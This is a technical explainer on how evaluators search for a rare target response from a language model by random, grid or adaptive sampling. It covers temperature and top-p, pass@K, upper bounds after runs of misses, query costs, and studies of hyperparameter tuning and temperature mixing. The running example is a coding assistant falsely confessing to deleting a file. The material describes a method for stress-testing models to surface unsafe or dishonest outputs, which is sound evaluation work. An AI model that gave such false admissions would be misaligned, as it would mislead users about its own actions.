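# Random, grid and adaptive search for a target response from a language model

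## What is searched, how it is scored and what a query costs

Evaluators of language models often need to know whether a model will ever give a certain response, such as a correct proof of a hard theorem, an unsafe instruction or a false admission, rather than how it usually responds. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a different output each time, and one try provides little evidence. Evaluators therefore have to make many tries and decide whether to choose them at random, from a fixed grid, or adaptively, using the results so far to choose the next one.

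Suppose a company's testers want to know whether its coding assistant will ever say it deleted a file that it never touched, when a user asks why the file is missing. The language model behind the assistant is the *target model*, and the false admission is the *target response*. The testers can define the target response as an exact string ("I deleted the file") or as a condition that the output must meet (it takes the blame for the deletion, in any wording). An exact string is easy to check but misses other wordings of the admission. A condition covers those too, but checking it takes some judgement.

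The *scorer*, which judges the outputs, can be a program that looks for a phrase, a person, or a second model with instructions. A *binary score* records only a hit or a miss. A *graded score* also records how close a miss came. For example, testers might give 0 to a flat denial, 0.5 to "I may have removed it" and 1 to a full admission. Scorers make mistakes, which do the most damage in a search that moves towards high scores.

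The testers can vary the wording of the question, the instructions that come before it, and numbers, such as the temperature, that control how the model draws its words. A *setting* is one combination of these. A *query* is one input sent to the model and one output received. The testers' *budget* is the number of queries they may make or dollars they may spend.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

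A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard conversion, where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

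P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

or softmax(z/T) for short. Take three tokens that could fill the gap in "I ___ the file", with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| moved | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| deleted | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Raising the temperature from T = 0.5 to T = 2 makes "deleted" almost twelve times likelier, but it doesn't always make a rare response likelier. A response is usually many tokens long, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of all of them. Suppose the admission needs the least likely token once and then the most likely token three times in a row, with the same three scores at every step. Its probability is then 1.0% at T = 0.5, 2.7% at T = 1 and 2.4% at T = 2. A higher temperature makes the unlikely first token more probable but the likely tokens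 after it less probable. The best temperature can therefore lie somewhere in the middle, at a point that depends on the response.

Two other controls exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws from them. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as nucleus sampling, does the same with the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

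Either cut can make a response impossible to get, no matter how many queries the search makes. At T = 1, "kept" and "moved" together hold 91% of the probability, so top-p at 0.9 removes "deleted". At T = 2 they hold only 81%, so "deleted" remains possible if the software applies the temperature before the cut.

Because these controls interact, a thorough evaluator has to test them in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. *Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied how such controls affect text quality, using six temperatures, seven values of k and five of p. It varied one control at a time, which makes 18 settings. Testing every combination would make 210 settings, or 21,000 queries for a single prompt at 100 queries per setting. This growth is part of why random search tends to beat a grid when there are many parameters.

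### The chance of a hit

Each output is a hit or a miss, depending on whether it shows the target behaviour. At a given setting, a single sampled output has some probability of being a hit, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. We write it as p, which is unrelated to the p in top-p.

The basic formula for repeated sampling follows in two steps. One output misses with probability 1 − p. Repeated queries at one setting are independent draws, so all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one hit is

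1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, a hundred queries give a 63% chance of at least one hit. A 95% chance requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 queries. The number required is roughly proportional to 1/p. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 2,995 queries for a rate of one in a thousand and 29,956 for one in ten thousand.

When the target response is a correct answer, researchers call the same quantity pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled outputs is correct. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses it to measure coverage, the fraction of a problem set that a model solves at least once in K attempts.

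There are two easy ways to get this number wrong. One is to estimate p from a modest sample and put the estimate into the formula. Say a model gets 2 answers right out of 100, and the evaluator wants pass@50. The formula with p = 0.02 gives 63.6%. But the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ bends downwards as p rises, so overestimates of p add less than underestimates take away, and the result is too low on average. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the usual remedy, with n samples of which c are correct:

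pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of K samples that contain no correct one. For 2 correct samples out of 100 and K = 50, the estimated chance of at least one correct sample is 75.3%, a sizeable correction.

The other mistake is to average p over questions before applying the formula. If a model solves half the questions in a set with p = 0.02 and can't solve the rest, the average p is 0.01, and the formula gives 95% coverage at 300 attempts per question. The real coverage is about 50%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

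### What a run without a hit shows

The same formula gives an upper bound on p when a search finds nothing. The largest p that leaves a 5% chance of n straight misses solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small p the solution is very nearly 3/n. So after n samples without a hit, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug studies of more than 30 patients in which nobody came to harm. Kaur applies the exact version to a safety test of 520 prompts with no harmful output and gets an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174.

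A run of misses puts only an upper bound on the response rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with no hits, the lower end of the exact interval is still zero, so n misses are compatible with any rate from zero to about 3/n. After 3,000 misses, the true rate could still be just under one in a thousand. At that rate, a model that answers a million such questions a day would give the response nearly a thousand times daily.

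The 3/n rule also assumes independent draws, but test prompts often come in families of paraphrases that succeed or fail together. By Kaur's rough correction, 520 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, are equivalent to about 274 independent prompts. In adaptive search, where an expert might send a hundred probes and base each one on the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. An evaluator who finds nothing in such a campaign therefore can't quote a bound of 3/100.

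Small but non-zero probabilities occur in practice. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 samples for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, and found non-zero failure rates in every model. About 5.5% of outputs failed even at temperature 0, where the software by convention takes the top-scoring token. That figure pools many prompts, so it may come more from a few prompts that fail every time than from many that fail occasionally.

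*The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared one and three outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict over 20 outputs to the same prompt. One output agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time, and three outputs agreed 95.1% of the time. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt, which is reasonable for learning what a model usually does but far too few for learning whether it ever gives a particular response. If the target response has probability p = 0.01, three samples include it 3% of the time, and 20 samples include it only 18% of the time.

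### Three ways to spend 1,200 queries

The testers in the missing-file example have settled on one wording of the question. They have 1,200 queries and are considering twelve temperatures. Unknown to them, the model gives the false admission at only one of the twelve, where p = 0.02, and p is zero at the other eleven.

A searcher who uses every query at one temperature has a one-in-twelve chance of picking the right one, and will almost certainly succeed if they do. They should therefore spread their queries across temperatures. For queries with different elicitation probabilities, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk.

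*Grid search* means trying every combination of a few chosen values for each parameter. When temperature is the only parameter, the grid is the list of twelve temperatures, with 100 queries at each. The 1,100 queries at the wrong temperatures cannot produce a hit, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 86.7%.

*Random search* means drawing each setting independently from a fixed distribution. If each query uses a random temperature, its chance of a hit is 0.02/12, and 1,200 queries give an 86.5% chance of at least one hit. This is slightly lower than with an even split because the right temperature may get 80 queries or 120, and getting 80 lowers the chance of a hit slightly more than getting 120 raises it.

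*Adaptive search* means using the scores so far to decide what to try next. Here the testers run 50 queries at each temperature, then run the remaining 600 at any temperature that has produced a hit. If none has, they divide the 600 evenly among all the temperatures. Their chance of finding at least one hit is 86.7%, exactly the same as with grid search.

Adaptive testers use information that the others ignore, but with a binary score, every result before the first hit is a miss. They could therefore have written down their sequence of temperatures up to that point in advance, as a fixed schedule. No fixed schedule of 1,200 queries beats an even one in this case, because an extra query always helps most at the temperature that has had the fewest.

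Adaptive search yields more hits once it has found the first. Grid and random search each yield 2 hits on average. The adaptive testers have a 63.6% chance of a hit in their first 600 queries, and if they get one, the other 600 queries bring 12 more on average. Overall, they can expect about 9 hits. The extra hits help if the testers want to measure p or collect enough false admissions to see what these have in common, but don't help if they only want a yes or a no.

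The order of the queries also matters if the testers plan to stop at the first hit. Finishing one temperature before starting the next gives them a 43% chance of a hit in the first 600 of the 1,200 queries. Cycling through all twelve temperatures raises that chance to 64%.

A graded score also helps before the first hit. Suppose one output in five at the working temperature scores at least a near miss ("I may have removed it"), and near misses never occur at other temperatures. Twenty queries per temperature would then identify the right one 98.8% of the time, leaving 960 queries to use there and making a hit almost certain. This gain depends entirely on near misses indicating where the hits are. If the assistant hedged most at a temperature where it never confessed, the testers would use their remaining queries at the wrong temperature.

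If a search finds no hits, the grid bounds p at about 3/100, or 3%, at each temperature. Random search bounds the average of p over all twelve temperatures at 3/1,200, or 0.25%, but this still allows p to be 3% at one temperature and zero at the other eleven.

### What the queries cost

Commercial models are priced by the token, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each query uses 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the testers' 1,200 queries cost $52.80. On GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists at $0.10 and $0.50, they cost 66 cents. If each output were instead a 20,000-token proof, the queries would cost about $965 on Fable 5.2.

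Repeating one long prompt is cheaper than trying many different ones, because providers discount input that they have recently processed. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread such input on Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal price. This favours drawing many samples from few prompts, though some questions require testing many prompts.

Scoring the outputs also costs money. Suppose a second model reads 2,000 tokens per output (the instructions, the question and the reply) and returns a 50-token verdict. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the mid-range Sonnet 5.5, so scoring all 1,200 outputs would cost $5.40. A person scoring one output a minute would take 20 hours, and would cost more than the Fable 5.2 queries at any wage above $2.64 an hour. A string match costs almost nothing and is good enough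 for some target responses.

Testers can send all the queries in a grid or random search at once and score the outputs at any time. In an adaptive search, they have to wait for each round's outputs and scores before starting the next. At 30 seconds a query, a search that adapted after every output would need ten hours for 1,200 queries.

Providers charge less for slower processing. Anthropic takes 50% off for batch processing. OpenAI takes 30% off its token rates on several models for a two-hour window, and 40% off for eight hours. A grid fits into one eight-hour window, but ten adaptive rounds at the same discount could take 80 hours, so an evaluator in a hurry has to pay full price for adaptive search. The two-round search in the example avoids most of this delay, and a few large rounds are often a sensible compromise.

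### What the evaluator can see and set

*Black-box access* means being able to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the model's weights. With text alone, the evaluator can only estimate p by counting hits, and a response with p = 0.000001 would take about three million queries to turn up with 95% probability. Some interfaces also report token probabilities, which let the evaluator calculate the probability of an exact string without waiting for the model to produce it. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the string's tokens, each given the ones before, and Jones and colleagues note that a single pass through the model is enough to compute it.

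Calculating a response's probability directly requires an interface that gives probabilities for tokens the evaluator chooses, not just those the model sampled. The calculation also covers only one exact string, whereas the testers care about false admissions in any wording. The probability of "I deleted the file" is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of a false admission, and may be far below it. Jones and colleagues accept this trade-off for most of their experiments. They describe repeated sampling as closer to what they want to measure, but say it takes a lot of computation.

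Several leading models no longer offer these controls. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without token probabilities or custom values for temperature and top-p. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. It gives the same warning for Claude Sonnet 5.

OpenRouter ignores a temperature setting that the model does not support, so testers who sent such a model a grid of twelve temperatures would get back twelve columns of results from the same setting. Any differences between the columns would be due to chance. Testers can still vary the prompt and, on some models, how long the model reasons. Anthropic offers an effort parameter for this on Claude Fable 5.1. Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can also set the temperature and see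 the token probabilities.

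## Random against grid search in tuning neural networks

The best-known comparison of random and grid search comes from training neural networks. Before training a network, a researcher must choose its *hyperparameters*, such as the number of units and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. In each trial, the researcher trains the network at one setting of the hyperparameters and measures its accuracy on images not used in training. A trial corresponds to a query to a language model, but takes far longer and gives a graded score.

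In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) reused eight image data sets on which they and three colleagues had tuned neural networks by grid search in 2007. The tasks included reading handwritten digits, some of them rotated or on distracting backgrounds, and telling tall rectangles from wide ones. The earlier grids covered seven hyperparameters and averaged 100 trials per data set. Bergstra and Bengio ran 256 trials per data set, with settings drawn at random from roughly the same ranges. Because the trials were independent, Bergstra and Bengio could also treat one large search as many small ones and measure how much the best result varied between them.

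Random searches of eight trials matched or beat the grids. This comparison used the 71 of the 256 trials that left the images unprocessed, as the grids had. The other trials processed the images first, which raised the number of hyperparameters to nine. In this larger space, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, because many of the processing options made the results worse. With 64 trials or more, it found better networks than it had in the smaller space. Adding four levels of one processing option to the grids would have raised their average size from 100 trials to about 500.

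The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the grid results came from the 2007 experiments. But the gap between eight trials and a hundred is too large for small differences in set-up to explain.

### Few parameters matter

Bergstra and Bengio explain the result by *low effective dimension*, meaning the score responds strongly to only a few parameters. For example, with two parameters, f(x₁, x₂) ≈ g(x₁), so x₂ hardly matters.

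Suppose the testers in the missing-file example vary temperature and top-p, and only temperature matters. A 10 by 10 grid tests ten temperatures, ten times each, while 100 random points test 100 different temperatures. Say the false admission appears only in a band covering 5% of the temperature range, but appears every time there. The grid's ten evenly spaced temperatures have about a 50% chance of including one in the band, so the grid produces either ten hits or none. Both searches average about five hits, but the random search has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one.

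The cost of random search depends on how many parameters matter, however many there are in total. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, gives a formula for this. If the good region covers half the range of each of m parameters that matter, it fills 2⁻ᵐ of the space, and the survey's formula for a 95% chance of landing in it is

K ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − 2⁻ᵐ)

where K is the number of random draws. That makes 5 draws if one parameter matters, 11 for two, 47 for four and 382 for seven. Adding a parameter that doesn't matter leaves these numbers unchanged, but multiplies the size of a grid by the number of values tried.

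To see whether a researcher could realistically lay a fine grid over only the parameters that matter, Bergstra and Bengio fitted a statistical model that estimates how sharply the score changes with each one. Between one and four of the seven parameters mattered, depending on the data set. The learning rate always did, but the others varied. The number of units mattered for plain rectangles, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate mattered for rectangles filled with photographs. A grid with four values for each of four parameters takes 256 trials, and different parameters might matter for the next data set.

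The differences in difficulty between data sets also fit this explanation. Two random trials often did reasonably well on data sets where only one or two parameters mattered, but random search consistently needed at least eight trials where three or four mattered.

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, found the same pattern in newer networks. They tuned seven parameters on each of three image models, using about 500 random trials per model, and the effective number of parameters was two for all three. They also tuned five parameters on each of two language models that classify text, using 1,024 random trials per model, and the effective number was one for both.

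They inferred the number of parameters that matter from how quickly random search improves. Near the best setting, the loss in score grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. Settings within a gap g of the best score therefore lie within a distance proportional to √g along each parameter that matters. If d parameters matter, the chance that a random draw lands among these settings is proportional to g^(d/2), so halving the gap takes 2^(d/2) times as many draws. That is about 1.4 times as many for one parameter, twice as many for two, and about 11 times as many for seven.

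### A target that fills 1% of the space

Bergstra and Bengio also ran a simulation that is closer to an evaluator's problem, because its score is binary. They hid a target filling 1% of a space with three or five parameters, and counted how often searches of up to 512 trials found it. The target was either a cube or a box of random proportions, often long and thin. Random search finds either shape within T trials with probability

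1 − 0.99ᵀ

which is the formula for repeated sampling with p = 0.01.

Some grids did better than random search on cubes, but most did worse than every other method, and none was competitive on the boxes. The arithmetic for five parameters shows why. A cube filling 1% of the space spans about 40% of each parameter's range, so a grid with three evenly spaced values per parameter, or 243 trials, always hits it. Random search with the same budget hits it 91% of the time. If the target is instead a slab that spans 1% of one parameter's range and the whole range of the other four, the grid hits it only about 3% of the time, because it tests just three values of that one parameter. Random search still hits it 91% of the time.

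The grid fails here because the slab lines up with its axes, so the grid's points hit or miss the slab in groups. Bergstra and Bengio note that a grid could do about as well as random search if the target lay at an angle to the axes.

They also tried point sets designed to spread more evenly than random ones. The Sobol sequence avoids both clumps and holes, and its points stay well spread when only some of the parameters matter. It beat random search by a few percentage points, mostly between 100 and 300 trials. Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal slices and puts one point in each, did no better than random search.

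A Sobol set's advantage of a few percentage points may not be worth the loss of independence between trials. With random search, an evaluator can stop early, add trials later or ignore one that crashed, and still have a random sample. Dropping a point from a Sobol set can leave a gap in its coverage. The 3/n bound on a run of misses also assumes independent trials, so it doesn't apply directly to a Sobol set.

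### Adaptive search with many parameters

Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older kind of layered network with up to 32 hyperparameters. A grid with only two values for each of 32 hyperparameters would need more than four billion trials. The 2007 team had instead tuned these networks by hand with the help of small grids, using earlier results to decide what to try next. They averaged 41 trials per data set, while Bergstra and Bengio used 128 for random search.

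The paper's abstract reports that random search equalled the experts on four of seven data sets and beat them on one. The body of the paper lists eight data sets, with random search better on one, equal on four and worse on three, despite having about three times as many trials as the experts. The experts were in effect searching adaptively, and they also carried lessons from one data set to the next. Bergstra and Bengio concluded that adaptive methods were the most promising direction where many parameters matter, with random search as the baseline to beat.

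*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes a later competition in which programs from 65 teams tuned machine learning models on 60 hidden problems. Each program had 128 trials per problem, in 16 rounds of eight, and 61 of the 65 beat random search. All of the top 20 used a model of the scores. Most of them used some form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings.

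In the competition, random search scored 75.8 and the winning program 93.5, on a scale where 0 is a single random guess and 100 is the best known result. Random search would have needed 15,512 trials to match the winner, 121 times as many as the winner used. The organisers had set out to show that Bayesian optimisation was better, but the programs ran without human help on problems their developers had never seen, so the result is hard to dismiss.

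Adaptive search did not always have a large advantage over random search. Two of the standard packages the organisers tested use evolutionary methods, which alter and recombine good settings. With default options, 128 trials with one package did only as well as 156 random trials, and 128 with the other did only as well as 220.

A method can also save many trials while improving the score only slightly. In *ExaTune*, Dick and Lonsway (2026) scored every setting on eight grids, 285,080 settings in all, so they knew the best score on each. On the seven grids where they compared methods, random searches of 100 trials tried between 0.09% and 2.1% of the settings but fell an average of just 0.0022 short of the best score. Three adaptive methods fell 0.0011 to 0.0015 short, and for most tuning both gaps are negligible.

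### The no-free-lunch theorem

Adaptive search can only gain if the scores seen so far carry information about settings not yet tried. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that without such information no method beats any other on average. Suppose there are finitely many settings and possible scores. Let f be one way of assigning scores to settings, and d a sequence of scores that a search might see in its first m trials. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

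Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible f. Random search, Bayesian optimisation and a method that deliberately heads for low scores therefore all perform equally well, averaged over all possible problems.

The argument depends on the assumption that every assignment of scores to settings counts equally. With three settings and a binary score, there are eight assignments. If the first two settings tried are misses, two assignments remain, one with a hit at the third setting and one with a miss. The same is true if the first two are hits, so the first two results do not help predict the third.

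Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the exact condition under which the no-free-lunch theorem holds for a finite set of problems: shuffling the scores among the settings must always give another problem in the set, and all the problems must be equally likely. They report that problems in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For example, if similar learning rates give similar accuracy, an adaptive search can exploit that pattern, but shuffling the scores would destroy it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorem is not a claim that all problems are equally likely. In his account, a method does well when it suits the problems it is used on, so anyone who prefers one method is assuming something about those problems.

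The theorem also counts only settings that the search has not tried before. In the missing-file example, near misses helped the testers because they could sample again at the same temperature, and the theorem does not cover that gain.

### What carries over to language models

A single score of a language model's response is much noisier than the error rates measured when tuning neural networks. Lourie and colleagues retrained an image model 128 times at each of several settings and found that, except at poor settings, its error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.0012. If a language model gives the target response with probability 0.02, a single binary score has a standard deviation of 0.14, more than a hundred times as large.

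This noise can remove most of random search's advantage over a grid. If the false admission appears in the same 5% temperature band with probability 0.02 instead of every time, the chance of at least one hit in 100 queries is 9.1% for the 10 by 10 grid and 9.5% for random search. Testing the same temperature ten times is now useful, because one query would probably miss even at the right temperature. Random search regains its advantage with more queries. At 10,000 queries the grid still has only ten temperatures, so its chance can't rise above 50%, while random search with a new temperature for every query is almost certain to succeed.

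An evaluator needs to repeat settings to learn which has the highest hit rate, but not to find a single hit. Distinguishing a setting with a 2% hit rate from one with a 1% rate takes about 2,300 queries per setting, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With few repeats, the highest observed rate is mostly luck. If 100 settings all have a 2% hit rate and each gets ten queries, there is an 80% chance that at least one produces two or more hits, an apparent rate of at least 20%. Bergstra and Bengio handled a milder version of this problem by averaging the test results of the leading trials, weighted by each trial's probability of being the best. Evaluators of language models can retest the apparent best setting with new queries.

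Missing a small region also matters more to an evaluator than to someone tuning a network. On one of Dick and Lonsway's grids, fewer than one setting in a thousand scored close to the best. Random search missed the best setting but still came within 0.0017 of its score. If a target response had appeared only at that setting, the search would have missed it. Complete grids also show sudden drops and second peaks that a search of 100 trials can't map, so they are useful to an evaluator who wants to know everywhere a response occurs. Safety tests that sweep the sampling controls can show which ones are worth mapping.

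Prompts are harder to put on a grid because they have no natural order or spacing. No prompt is halfway between a polite question and an angry accusation, for example. Testers can build a grid from categories such as the user's language, tone and job, but they have to choose the categories, and neighbouring cells may not behave alike. The most rugged of Dick and Lonsway's grids included several unordered choices, and 35% of its settings were local peaks. Part of that ruggedness may be an artefact, because Dick and Lonsway put these options in alphabetical order to decide which settings were neighbours.

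Random search needs only a way to draw prompts independently, for example from a log of real users' questions or from a second model that writes them, so testers don't have to define axes. The chance of finding the target response at least once in T queries is still 1 − 0.99ᵀ if each query, with its prompt drawn this way, has a 1% chance of producing it. The result depends on the source of the prompts. If testers draw from a log that contains no angry accusations, they won't learn how the assistant answers one.

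## One temperature or many: searching for correct answers to hard problems

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code, so researchers can score millions of samples on such problems. They have used these problems to compare searches at one temperature with searches at many. The target response is a correct answer, the question stays the same, and the evaluator decides how to divide K samples among temperatures.

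The usual measure is pass@K. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the unbiased estimator given earlier and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature rose with K. For a small version of Codex, it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100, because variety matters more than reliability when only one sample in 100 has to be right. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) also reports that higher temperatures lower the quality of a single draw but often raise the number of valid answers found over many draws.

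Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, instead recommended temperature 0. They gave multiple-choice exams to nine models, with ten attempts per question, and found no significant change in average accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1, so they chose 0 because it makes results easier to reproduce. But average accuracy depends mostly on questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. On two of the ten exams, accuracy on individual problems varied significantly with temperature while the average stayed about the same.

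### Pooling thirteen temperatures

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, looked at hard questions, whose results are lost in an average. They tested four open-weight Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. Two were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The others were difficult problems from MATH-500, programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and Hi-ToM, which uses stories to test whether a model can track what each character believes. For each question, they drew 1,024 samples at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, and one sample at temperature 0.

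The samples pooled from all the temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more questions, on average, than the samples at T = 0.6 alone. The gain ranged from 0.8 points for the largest model on MATH-500 to 18 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on Hi-ToM.

This comparison sets a pool of 12,289 samples per question against 1,024 samples, so the pool would probably have won even if temperature made no difference. If each sample had a 0.0005 chance of being correct at every temperature, 1,024 samples would contain a correct answer 40% of the time, and 12,289 samples would contain one 99.8% of the time.

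Wu and colleagues also ran a fairer check on one model and one benchmark, drawing 13,312 samples per question from Qwen3-4B at T = 0.7 on AIME 2025, slightly more than the pool had. The samples after the first 1,024 solved nothing new, and the pool was still 6.67 points ahead (two questions out of 30). In their main table, the gain for the same model and benchmark is 13.3 points (four questions), but it is measured from T = 0.6. If the pooled total was the same in both comparisons, half of that gain came from using 0.7 instead of 0.6.

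The extra samples at T = 0.7 at first seemed to solve more questions. Wu and colleagues then had GPT-5 compare the reasoning with human solutions, and it classed the new successes as lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right about 13 times in 13,312 attempts. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5 to check every AIME problem that a model got right less than 3% of the time, but they did not use this check on the other benchmarks. Guessing is a particular worry on Hi-ToM, which had the largest gain and where they report that weaker models sometimes succeed for spurious reasons. It matters less for programs, which have to pass a large set of private tests.

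The evidence that different temperatures solve different questions is also weaker than it looks. In one example, Qwen3-4B solved a trigonometry problem twice in 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If the two temperatures were equally good, two correct samples would still fall in the same batch about half the time. With 1,024 samples, a question that the model answers correctly with probability 0.001 per sample would count as solved 64% of the time. A chart of which temperatures solve which hard questions will therefore show differences even between temperatures that are equally good.

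### Temperature profiles

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured more precisely how temperature affects the answers to each question. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. For the harder programming questions, they drew about 10,000 at each temperature.

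A question's *temperature profile*, P(T), is its success probability as a function of temperature. At T = 0 the model always gives the same answer, so P is either 0 or 1. At very high temperatures the output is incoherent and P is close to 0. Nearly every profile had a single peak. Some started at 1 and fell, while others started at 0, rose and then fell.

The measured success rates rarely departed from a single-peaked shape by more than chance would explain, which is evidence for that shape. The fitted curves are not evidence for it, because Orly and colleagues forced them to have one peak. The false admission described earlier also fits this shape, since it was most likely at a middle temperature.

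They define the *hardness* of a question at a given temperature as

H = −1 / ln(1 − P)

which is the number of samples that gives a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. For small P it is close to 1/P, so a question with P = 0.01 has a hardness of about 100. The chance of success after K samples is 1 − e^(−K/H). The hardness of a question without reference to a temperature means its hardness at the best one.

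A question's *efficient range* is the set of temperatures at which P is at least half its peak. This range narrowed slowly as questions got harder. On MATH-500, a tenfold increase in hardness narrowed it by 0.39 for Qwen3-8B and by only 0.05 for Mistral. When Orly and colleagues excluded questions that peaked near zero, harder questions usually peaked at higher temperatures. On MATH-500, the average peak temperature rose from 0.74 to 0.90 for GPT-OSS, but fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B. The ranges still overlapped a lot. Even where they overlapped least on MATH-500, a single temperature was within the efficient range of at least a third of the questions.

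### Dividing 100 samples between two temperatures

Suppose an evaluator has 100 samples for each of two questions and must use the same mix of temperatures for both, because they don't know which question is which. Each sample has a probability p = 0.10 of answering question A correctly at a low temperature, and p = 0.02 of answering question B correctly at a high one. Neither question is solvable at the other temperature.

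With all 100 samples at one temperature, the evaluator solves at most half the questions on average. Splitting them evenly between the two temperatures solves A 99.5% of the time and B, the harder question, 63.6% of the time, for an average of 81.5%. Using 30 samples at the low temperature and 70 at the high one raises the average to 85.7%, because A's rate falls only to 95.8% while B's rises to 75.7%.

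Orly and colleagues solve the same problem for hundreds of questions and dozens of temperatures. Let Pᵢⱼ be the chance that one sample at temperature j solves question i, and let Kⱼ be the number of samples at temperature j. The share of questions left unsolved, averaged over n questions, is

(1/n) Σᵢ exp(Σⱼ Kⱼ ln(1 − Pᵢⱼ))

and the task is to minimise it with the Kⱼ adding up to K. The expression in the exponent is linear in the Kⱼ, which makes the whole sum convex if the Kⱼ can be fractions. A convex problem has no false minimum in which a solver can get stuck. Orly and colleagues therefore find the best fractional mixture with standard software and then search the whole numbers around it.

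The advantage of mixing depends on how badly each question does at the other's temperature. The table repeats the example with A and B each keeping some of their success rate there:

| Success rate at the other temperature | Best single temperature | Even split | Best split (low/high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 81.5% | 85.7% (29/71) |
| A fifth of the best rate | 86.7% | 85.0% | 89.7% (16/84) |
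| Half of the best rate | 93.1% | 89.0% | 93.1% (0/100) |

If the rate for each question falls to a fifth of its best value, mixing temperatures gains only three points over using the high temperature alone. If it falls to half, mixing gains nothing, and an even split is four points worse than a single temperature.

Orly and colleagues also prove that an optimal mixture never needs more temperatures than there are questions, so a single temperature is always best for one question. But an evaluator with one unsolved problem usually doesn't know which temperature that is, and can spread samples across several in case one guess is wrong. The same formula applies if each i stands for a possible profile of the problem instead of a separate question.

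### Why mixing gains little

Orly and colleagues explain the small gains from mixing by two *dulling effects*. The *short-sampling effect* is the cost of giving each temperature fewer samples. Suppose two questions peak at different temperatures, each with success rate P_E, and both have rate P_C at a compromise temperature in between. Splitting K samples between the peaks gives each question only K/2 useful ones, so to a first approximation splitting wins only if

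P_E > 2P_C

With P_E = 0.04, P_C = 0.03 and K = 50, the compromise solves each question 78% of the time and the split 64%. If P_C were 0.01, the compromise would solve each question only 39% of the time. For bell-shaped profiles, the threshold falls from 2 to about 1.65 because each question can still be solved at temperatures away from its own peak.

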